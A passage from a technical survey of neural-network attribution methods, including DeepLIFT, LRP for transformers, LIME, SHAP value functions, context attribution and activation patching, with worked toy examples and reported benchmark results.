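Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT divides up the output's difference from a baseline instead of the output itself. It first runs the network on the baseline input and records every unit's activation. Its Rescale rule then replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input, both relative to the baseline.

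In the two-feature network with a baseline of (0, 0), the sum entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is −1/−2, or 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each feature gets $1 \times (-1) \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$. The ratio is nonzero even though the ReLU's slope at the input is 0, because the ratio is calculated over the whole change from the baseline.

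Ancona and colleagues showed that with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule give the same attributions if the network has no biases and its nonlinear functions output 0 for an input of 0. They also describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Integrated Gradients, because it averages the slope separately at each nonlinear function instead of averaging the slope of the whole network along a path.

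Biases also cause sudden jumps in gradient times input scores, which DeepLIFT avoids. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input rises from just below 10 to just above, the output barely changes, but the input's gradient times input score jumps from 0 to about 10, offset by a score of −10 for the bias. DeepLIFT's score for the input rises smoothly from 0.

The Rescale rule can still give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two inputs as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. For inputs (3, 2) and a zero baseline, the rule gives the first input 0 and the second 2, although the output would fall if either input dropped to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative contributions to the ReLU and averages each group's effect when it is added first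 and when it is added last. In this example, it gives each input a score of 1.

DeepLIFT can also violate completeness when a network multiplies units, if it uses ordinary slopes for the product. Ancona and colleagues show this with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (2, 1), the output is 1 higher than at the zero baseline, but each feature gets a score of 1, for a total of 2. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a separate rule that split the joint effect of two multiplied units equally, which would give each feature 0.5.

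### Guided Backpropagation

An ordinary gradient becomes zero at any ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also sets the signal to zero wherever the backward signal is negative. The method was meant to show which parts of an image activate a unit deep inside the network, and its pictures were much sharper than those from ordinary gradients.

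Clipping removes evidence against a class and can also remove evidence for it. In the two-feature network, the features raise the output by lowering $h$, so the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1. Guided Backpropagation discards this signal and gives both features a score of 0 at every input, even where the true slopes are 1.

| Method | Score of each feature at (0.25, 0.25) | Score of each feature at (1, 1) |
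|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.25 | 0 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.25 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 0 |

The sharp attribution maps are poor evidence about the network's decision. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, whatever the network decides. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the argument to the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. It proves that in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, filtering out negative terms gives a map approximately proportional to the input.

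A ReLU without a bias is active only if its weight vector is less than 90 degrees from the input. Adding many such vectors with positive coefficients cancels their components perpendicular to the input, so the sum points along the input. Negative coefficients would disrupt this, but the clipping removes them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show what input information reaches the decision rather than scoring individual pixels. However, a random network also produces such a map, so the resemblance to the image is little evidence of what the network learned.

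### Rules for transformers

Today's language models are transformers, which contain operations that the original LRP rules don't handle well. The main one is attention, which lets each token collect information from other tokens. For every token, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query with every token's key to get a list of numbers, and softmax turns these into attention weights $A_{ji}$ that sum to 1 for each receiving token $j$. The output for token $j$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors $V_i$:

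$$O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i$$

Here the network multiplies activations by each other rather than by fixed weights. It also has normalization layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers used LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not in the layers of ordinary neurons between them. One version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. This is simple, but it doesn't explain why the network attended to one token rather than another.

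Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed rules for each of the three operations:

- **Products.** Each term $A_{ji} V_i$ gets relevance in proportion to its contribution, and its two factors get half each.
- **Softmax.** If the inputs to softmax are $z_i$, its outputs are $A_i$ and the outputs' relevances are $R_i$, then input $i$ gets $z_i (R_i - A_i \sum_k R_k)$. This comes from a linear approximation at the current input. Some relevance remains in a constant term, because softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are 0.
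- **Normalization.** The rule treats the divisor as a constant, so relevance passes through unchanged. A linear approximation at the current input would lose almost all of it, because making the whole vector slightly larger has almost no effect on the normalized result.

Software can apply these rules in one backward pass by changing how it computes the gradient at each operation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this approach for forecasting models, multiplying each input by the modified gradient.

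### How well the rules work

Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores by replacing tokens or image patches, once from the most to the least important and once in reverse. They measured the area between the two resulting output curves, where a higher value means the scores separate important from unimportant features better. The table shows results for the language model Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and an image transformer, ViT-B-16. Attention rollout multiplies attention weights across layers.

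| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word on Wikipedia | ViT-B-16, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 1.31 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

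AttnLRP did best on all three tasks, but most of its lead on photographs came from the gamma rule rather than from how it handles attention. Achtibat and colleagues used this rule, which favors positive contributions and reduces noise, in the image model's linear layers. CP-LRP with the same rule scored 6.06. The gamma rule has a setting that users must tune.

The AttnLRP paper also traces a prediction to single neurons. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP gave a high rank to a neuron that responds to text about cold. Switching that neuron off while strongly amplifying a neuron for sweets made the model write about a candy store. Because the experiment changed both neurons at once, it doesn't show how much the first one mattered. Relevance Patching, a later method, uses LRP rules to estimate the effects of swapping internal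 activations.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores from the rule for products depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 2, 3 and 4, their product is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the features get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. This violates implementation invariance, since both orders compute the same function. The paper confirms the problem with two small attention networks that had the same weights and outputs but multiplied in different orders. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

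They then compared scores with the effect of removing each token alone, using BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the averages were close, at 0.26 and 0.25. Skipping the softmax rule helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute the softmax rule's weaker results to its linear approximation: if the inputs to softmax are large but similar, the attention weights look even, although removing one input could change them a lot.

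These correlations test whether the scores agree with the effects of removing one input at a time, not whether they divide the output correctly. In the product example, removing any one feature lowers the output by 24, so the three effects add up to 72, three times the output. On the short reviews, AttnLRP also did slightly better than CP-LRP when You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, with 0.83 against 0.79. The better set of rules therefore depends on which effect the user wants the scores to match.

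Researchers keep adding LRP rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also assigns relevance to the information about each token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules to the basic operations that the software records, so users don't have to write new rules for every architecture. Having many rules to choose from makes comparisons with other methods harder to interpret. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found that LRP was the most faithful method on all the tested models of gene activity, but it used the same evaluation to choose the LRP rules for each model, so part of LRP's lead may come from tuning.

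### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Attention weights seem like ready-made importance scores because the network has already computed them, they are never negative, and they sum to 1. It is natural to read a weight of 0.8 as 80% of the importance.

In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied text models that used attention on top of a recurrent network, which reads tokens one after another. The attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient scores, and Jain and Wallace could often find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. For example, if two tokens have the same value vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.1 and 0.9.

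Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so changing the weights for one input doesn't show that a trained model would use the alternative. They instead trained entire models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. This was sometimes possible, but the alternative weights worked less well than the originals for guiding a simpler model that processed each word separately. The original weights therefore carried information about which words were useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. The weights may offer a plausible account of the prediction, but not the only possible one.

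The two results are compatible, and neither shows that an attention weight measures contribution. A token with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing to the attention output if its value vector is zero. Achtibat et al. add that the weights are the same whichever class or next token is being explained, and that they leave out the rest of the network, including neurons that store facts. You et al. cite experiments in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns instead of learned ones.

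Attention rollout addresses only the problem of having many layers. It multiplies the attention matrices to estimate how much each input token reaches the final layer, but still ignores the values. A study by You and colleagues found that its correlation with single removals was only 0.08 on the short reviews and 0.04 on the longer ones. On Llama 2, it did worse than random scores in both of Achtibat and colleagues' tests. Weighting the attention by gradients, which depend on the chosen output, raised its Wikipedia score from −3.49 to 9.79, second only to AttnLRP.

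## Removing features: occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Removal methods delete parts of the input, run the model again and compare the results. Unlike gradients and relevance propagation, they need only the model's outputs, not access to its internals, so they also work on models without useful gradients, such as decision trees. One explanation can take thousands of runs. The user also has to decide what to put in place of the deleted parts, and this choice can change the scores completely.

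### Occlusion

The simplest removal method deletes one part of the input at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered different parts of a photograph with a gray square and recorded the classifier's output. They wanted to know whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. If $x_{-P}$ is the input with part $P$ covered, the score of that part is

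$$a_P = f(x) - f(x_{-P})$$

Occlusion takes one run of the network for the original input and one for each part removed. The size of the parts matters because a small square leaves most of the evidence in place, while a large one can't show where the evidence is. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and finds 35 a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

In the two-feature network at (1, 1), occlusion gives both features a score of 0, because either one alone keeps the output at 1. When the network multiplies features, the scores can add up to several times the output, as they did for the product of 2, 3 and 4.

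Both results are correct removal effects, but they describe each feature only in the presence of all the others. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give a general formula that also covers smaller sets:

$$a_i = \sum_{S} w_S \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of features that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Occlusion puts all the weight $w_S$ on the set that contains every feature except $i$.

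### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) deletes several features at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the input as a list $z$ of ones and zeros. For a text, these mark which words are present, and for an image, which patches of similar pixels are visible rather than grayed out. LIME then makes random copies with some parts deleted, runs the model on each copy, and looks for the linear function $g$ that minimizes

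$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, so copies with fewer deletions count more. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. LIME lets only a fixed number of them be nonzero, to keep the explanation readable. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by an image network took about 10 minutes.

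LIME scores can reveal that an accurate classifier relies on irrelevant words. In an example from the LIME paper, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on held-out data, but LIME gave high scores to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

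The width $\sigma$ affects what LIME measures. In the two-feature network, the input (1, 1) has four possible copies, with outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose LIME uses each copy once, measures Euclidean distance and includes a constant term in $g$. A very large $\sigma$ gives each feature a score of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$ the score is 0.27, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ it is 0.02, close to the occlusion score of 0. The score falls because a narrower kernel gives less weight to the copy with both features missing, the only one with a different output.

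Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that some behavior can't be explained in terms of the chosen parts. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear function will fit it well there. They suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and reporting it to the user.

### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their popular method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this idea. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. One adds the features in some order, credits each with the change it causes, and averages over all possible orders. For $n$ features, this gives

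$$a_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In the two-feature network with a baseline of (0, 0), $v$ is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. The feature added first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each feature averages 0.5 over the two orders. Occlusion measures only what a feature adds when it comes last, which is 0 for both.

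Shapley proved that this is the only division of $v$ that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity, four of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which breaks any game into simple games that have value 1 if everyone in a certain group is present. The axioms require the value of each simple game to be split equally among the group's members, with nothing for anyone else. The two-feature network is the simple game for $\{x_1\}$, plus the one for $\{x_2\}$, minus the one for $\{x_1, x_2\}$, so the first feature gets $1 + 0 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

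Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different set of requirements. The main one, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same, whichever other features are present. LIME's usual kernel can violate consistency, completeness or both.

### Reducing the cost

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating $v$ for all $2^n$ sets of features, which is about a million sets for 20 features and a billion for 30. Each evaluation may take many runs of the model.

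The direct shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. This gives the right answer on average, and four times as many orders halve the typical error. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead estimates all the scores together with a regression like LIME's. It drops the limit on the number of non-zero coefficients and gives each set the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

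where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a set of two gets 1/8. Very small and very large sets count most because they show a feature's effect nearly alone or nearly last. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the linear function to match the model exactly there and so guarantees completeness.

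In the two-feature network, these constraints require the constant to be 0 and the scores to sum to 1. The other two sets both have an output of 1 and equal weights, so the best fit is again 0.5 each. The regression gives exact Shapley values when it uses all the sets, but in practice KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the sets. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that regression was much more accurate than averaging over sampled orders for two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100 features.

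Algorithms that use the model's structure can compute Shapley values even faster. TreeSHAP computes exact values for a collection of decision trees in time proportional to the product of the number of trees, the leaves per tree and the square of the tree depth. For neural networks, Deep SHAP passes DeepLIFT's ratios backward through the layers, which is fast but generally approximate.

### What "absent" means

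None of these formulas determines $v(S)$, known as the value function. A network with 20 inputs can't run on 12, so something has to fill the gaps. The examples so far used a single baseline. SHAP usually averages over many possible values instead, and there are two main ways to choose them:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

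Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data, $x_S$ holds the values of the remaining features, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds those of the missing ones. The marginal version replaces the missing features with values from randomly chosen data points, regardless of the values in $x_S$. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with $x_S$. The two versions are equal if the missing features are independent of the remaining ones.

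*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example in which they differ. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. In the data, half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the two features are always equal. The table shows the attributions for the output at (1, 1).

| Features kept | Marginal: inputs tried | Marginal: average output | Conditional: inputs tried | Conditional: average output |
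|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1/2 | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1/2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional values are 1/4 each, so $x_2$ gets half the credit although the model never uses it. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem because the axioms apply to $v$, not $f$, and keeping $x_2$ changes the conditional $v$ by revealing the value of $x_1$.

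The marginal version has a different problem because it runs the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Training does little to constrain a model's behavior on such off-distribution inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's license. For images, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any picture with many black pixels "dog". If black pixels replace missing ones, the explanation for a picture of a real dog may largely reflect that tendency.

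### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model should treat its inputs as the causes of its output. To find the effect of an input, one sets it to a value and leaves the others as they were. Setting $x_2$ to 1 in the model's input doesn't change $x_1$, even if the corresponding facts in the world always occur together. Janzing and colleagues therefore think SHAP should be defined with marginal averages. Lundberg and Lee had defined it with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute.

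Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. With two features, it averages the scores from two opposite causal assumptions. In the example, the credits are 1/2 and 0 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and 0 and 1/2 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, even if neither causes the other. Rozenfeld regards the marginal version's unrealistic inputs as a practical problem that better data or models could reduce.

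This is a strong objection to using conditional scores to show which features cause the model's output, but a weaker one to using them to show which features are informative about it, since someone who knows only that $x_2$ is 1 can predict the output.

### The case for conditional values

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional version on two grounds. The first is that models can give erratic outputs on spliced inputs. They generated data sets of 10,000 points with 20 features, in which 1% of the points were outliers because their first five features contradicted the other fifteen. They then trained outlier detectors that made no mistakes, and counted an explanation as wrong if those five features didn't get the five highest scores. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level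 and two thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

The test is unusually unfavorable to marginal values because computing them mixes feature values from different data points. This creates unlikely combinations, which are what an outlier detector responds to. Mixing would not cause this problem for a model that adds up its inputs.

Their second argument is that conditional scores describe how well each feature predicts the label if the classifier's probabilities are perfectly accurate. In that case, the conditional $v(S)$ equals the true probability of the label given the features in $S$. Frye and colleagues checked this with a model that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They trained another 1,024 models, one for every subset of the ten answers, and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results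 agreed with the original model's conditional scores but not with its marginal ones.

Conditional Shapley values are therefore good for finding which inputs carry information but poor for finding which ones a model uses. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, likewise treats the conditional and marginal versions as answers to different questions. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal values by default. Conditional values require an estimate of how the missing features depend on every possible set of remaining ones, which is difficult for images and text. Frye and colleagues trained a second network to make this estimate, and its errors can affect the scores.

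People may prefer a less realistic way to fill in missing features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that samples each missing feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among the missing features. The analysts in the study rated this variant the clearest.

### Models that hide what they use

Because marginal scores depend on how a model behaves on inputs outside the data distribution, someone can change the scores without changing how the model treats real cases. In the example with two equal features, replacing the model $f = x_1$ with $f = x_2$ changes no real prediction, but the marginal score of $x_1$ falls from 1/2 to 0. If $x_1$ is a person's sex and $x_2$ is a perfect stand-in for it, the new model treats men and women exactly as the old one did, even though sex now has a score of 0.

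Frye and colleagues showed the same effect with census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, but its average marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes work by Slack and colleagues on deceptive models that rely only on a sensitive feature, such as race, when the input is realistic, but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that the explanation method creates. The sensitive feature then gets a score of zero. That score is false for every real person, whereas a zero in the census example may be literally true, because the network may have stopped using that column and relied on related ones.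 The same weakness affects any method that relies on unrealistic inputs, including occlusion and LIME, and it complicates tests that judge scores by deleting the top features. Conditional values avoid it only to the extent that the filled-in values are realistic.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

Language models often answer questions from documents in the prompt, and users may want to know which passage an answer came from. Removal suits this task because a passage is easy to delete. The usual attribution target is the log-probability of the answer that the model has already given. *AttriBoT*, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes it, approximates the score

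$$a_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt without passage } i)$$

This is occlusion for text. Much like LIME, ContextCite deletes random sets of passages and fits a sparse linear model, while *TokenShapley* (2025) estimates Shapley values for single tokens. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that ContextCite needs the model's logits, so the paper's ContextCite experiments had to run on a local machine.

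Computing exact occlusion scores for a prompt with 1,000 passages takes 1,001 runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by giving each passage a variable that ranges from 0 (fully visible) to 1 (hidden from the network's attention). Backpropagation computes the gradient for all these variables at once, but the gradient alone can give a poor estimate of the effect of hiding a passage completely. The algorithm therefore also estimates the curvature and higher-order terms from how the gradient changes in random directions. It does a separate exact run for each passage whose estimate seems likely to have a large error.

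If the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, the number of model evaluations needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however many passages there are. Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than twice as many evaluations, although each one takes more computation than an ordinary run. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of evaluations by more than a constant factor.

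Liaw and colleagues tried the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with 12 passages and a question about the color that a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh passage contained the answer, and deleting it lowered the log-probability most. They scored that passage exactly and estimated the scores of the other eleven from 8 random directions, repeating this in 128 trials. The estimates varied less than those of an earlier method with the same number of directions. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they measured, which fits the assumption but doesn't establish it for other prompts. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say 12 direct deletions might have been faster.

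A faster calculation doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If two passages contain the answer, deleting either one changes little, so both score close to 0, like the features in the two-feature network. Scores can also be low because the model can answer without either passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* proposes a simple rule meant to detect this second case. A passage counts as support for the answer only if it gets at least an equal share of the total positive score, and otherwise the rule attributes the answer to what the model learned in training. Two copies of the only useful passage could both fail this test, even if the model couldn't answer without them.

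## Importance of neurons, attention heads and other components

The previous sections mostly covered methods that score inputs. Researchers can apply the same calculations to activations to estimate how much an output depends on each internal part of the network. They use these scores to look for circuits, small subsets of a model's components that they believe are enough to produce a given behavior.

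In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. Each attention layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is the layer of neurons after attention. Every head and block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which all later components take as input. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) had 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

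### Conductance

Conductance extends Integrated Gradients to hidden neurons. As the input moves from the baseline $x'$ to $x$, the activation $y$ of a neuron changes too. The neuron's conductance is the part of the change in output that passes through it:

$$C_y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

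The first integral is slow to compute because it sums over the routes from every input through the neuron. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) uses the chain rule to derive the second, which shows that conductance is Integrated Gradients applied to a hidden layer, along the path the layer's activations take. We can therefore compute it by multiplying the neuron's change at each step by the output's slope with respect to the neuron, then adding up the products. Completeness holds for each layer, so the conductances of its neurons sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

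In the two-feature network, the hidden unit $h$ has a conductance of 1, because its fall from 1 to 0 accounts for the entire rise in the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether such scores predict the effect of ablating neurons in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from the baseline, reset them to their baseline values, and compared the change in output with the neurons' total score. DeepLIFT's error was 8% lower than conductance's in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second. Multiplying each neuron's slope by its change from the baseline did about as well as conductance. Completeness does not rule out such errors, because it guarantees the right total only for a whole layer.

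### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a neutral value and reruns the rest of the network. The usual replacements are zero, the component's average over a dataset, and its value on a random other input. The choice of replacement can determine the result. At the input (1, 1), setting $h$ to zero changes nothing, while setting it to its baseline value of 1 reduces the output to 0. If all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common in the data, the average of $h$ is 1/4, and using that as the replacement lowers the output to 0.75.

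Activation patching takes the replacement from a chosen contrasting input. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", and a contrasting prompt switches the names so that it is "John". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one head's activation $a$ with its activation $a'$ from the second, and recomputes the later layers. The effect is

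$$\Delta = f(a') - f(a)$$

where $f$ is usually the difference between the two names' logits.

Patching gives a head an effect of zero if the head does the same thing on both prompts, so what the scores explain depends on the contrasting prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out in *MIB* (2025) that if that prompt contains a random name, the scores explain why the model prefers the right name to a random one. An advantage of patching is that it only gives a component values that occur on some input, although the new value may never occur together with the other components' activations.

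*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these interventions on one scale, where +1 is the component's original value and −1 is its value on the contrasting prompt. With the baseline as the contrast, zero ablation of $h$ is at +1, mean ablation at +0.5 and patching at −1. Zero ablation therefore left $h$ unchanged, so its null result is not evidence of whether $h$ matters.

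### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component and prompt. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect from the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a f(a)$$

This is gradient times input applied to activations, with the contrasting prompt as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components, but the method has the same problem with saturation as gradient times input.

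The two-feature network shows the problem when we patch the sum that enters the ReLU, $z = 1 - x_1 - x_2$, which is −1 at the input and 1 at the baseline. The ReLU is flat at −1, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0, but replacing $z$ with its baseline value lowers the output by 1.

| Intervention at the input (1, 1) | True change in output | Attribution patching | Integrated Gradients version |
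|---|---|---|---|
| Set $h$ to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $h$ to its baseline value, 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Set $z$ to its baseline value, 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The Integrated Gradients version averages the slope as the activation moves from $a$ to $a'$. As $z$ rises from −1 to 1, the output's slope is 0 for the first half and −1 for the second. The average slope is therefore −0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives −1.

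When only one component moves, completeness guarantees that this integral equals the exact patching effect, apart from the error of using a limited number of points. But each component then needs its own series of forward and backward passes, which takes more computation than patching it exactly. Other versions reduce the computation by moving many components together. Mueller and colleagues describe two such versions. The first moves the model's input from one prompt to the other, and the second moves the activations one layer at a time. Both can score many components at once, but completeness no longer guarantees that each component's score matches its exact patching effect.

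### How accurate the estimates are

Relevance Patching keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The table shows the correlations for four of the models.

| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching | MLP outputs: Relevance Patching | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: Relevance Patching |
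|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

The 0.006 for GPT-2 Large is the most extreme result in the study. Attribution patching was already accurate for attention outputs in most of the models. Relevance Patching did worst in the largest model, Qwen2 with 7 billion weights. Relevance Patching's rules treat the divisors in normalization layers as constants, which removes one source of error in the gradient. The method would still give 0 for $z$ in the two-feature network, because LRP's coefficient for a ReLU equals the slope.

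Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the errors to curvature in the rest of the network. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the activation, the true effect is

$$\Delta = \delta \cdot \nabla_a f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched neuron's own nonlinear function, but that curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network, which was 2 to 66 times as large. Zhang and Wang therefore compute the second term directly, and divide its size by the size of the first to get a score that warns of inaccurate estimates. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged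 estimates were that far off.

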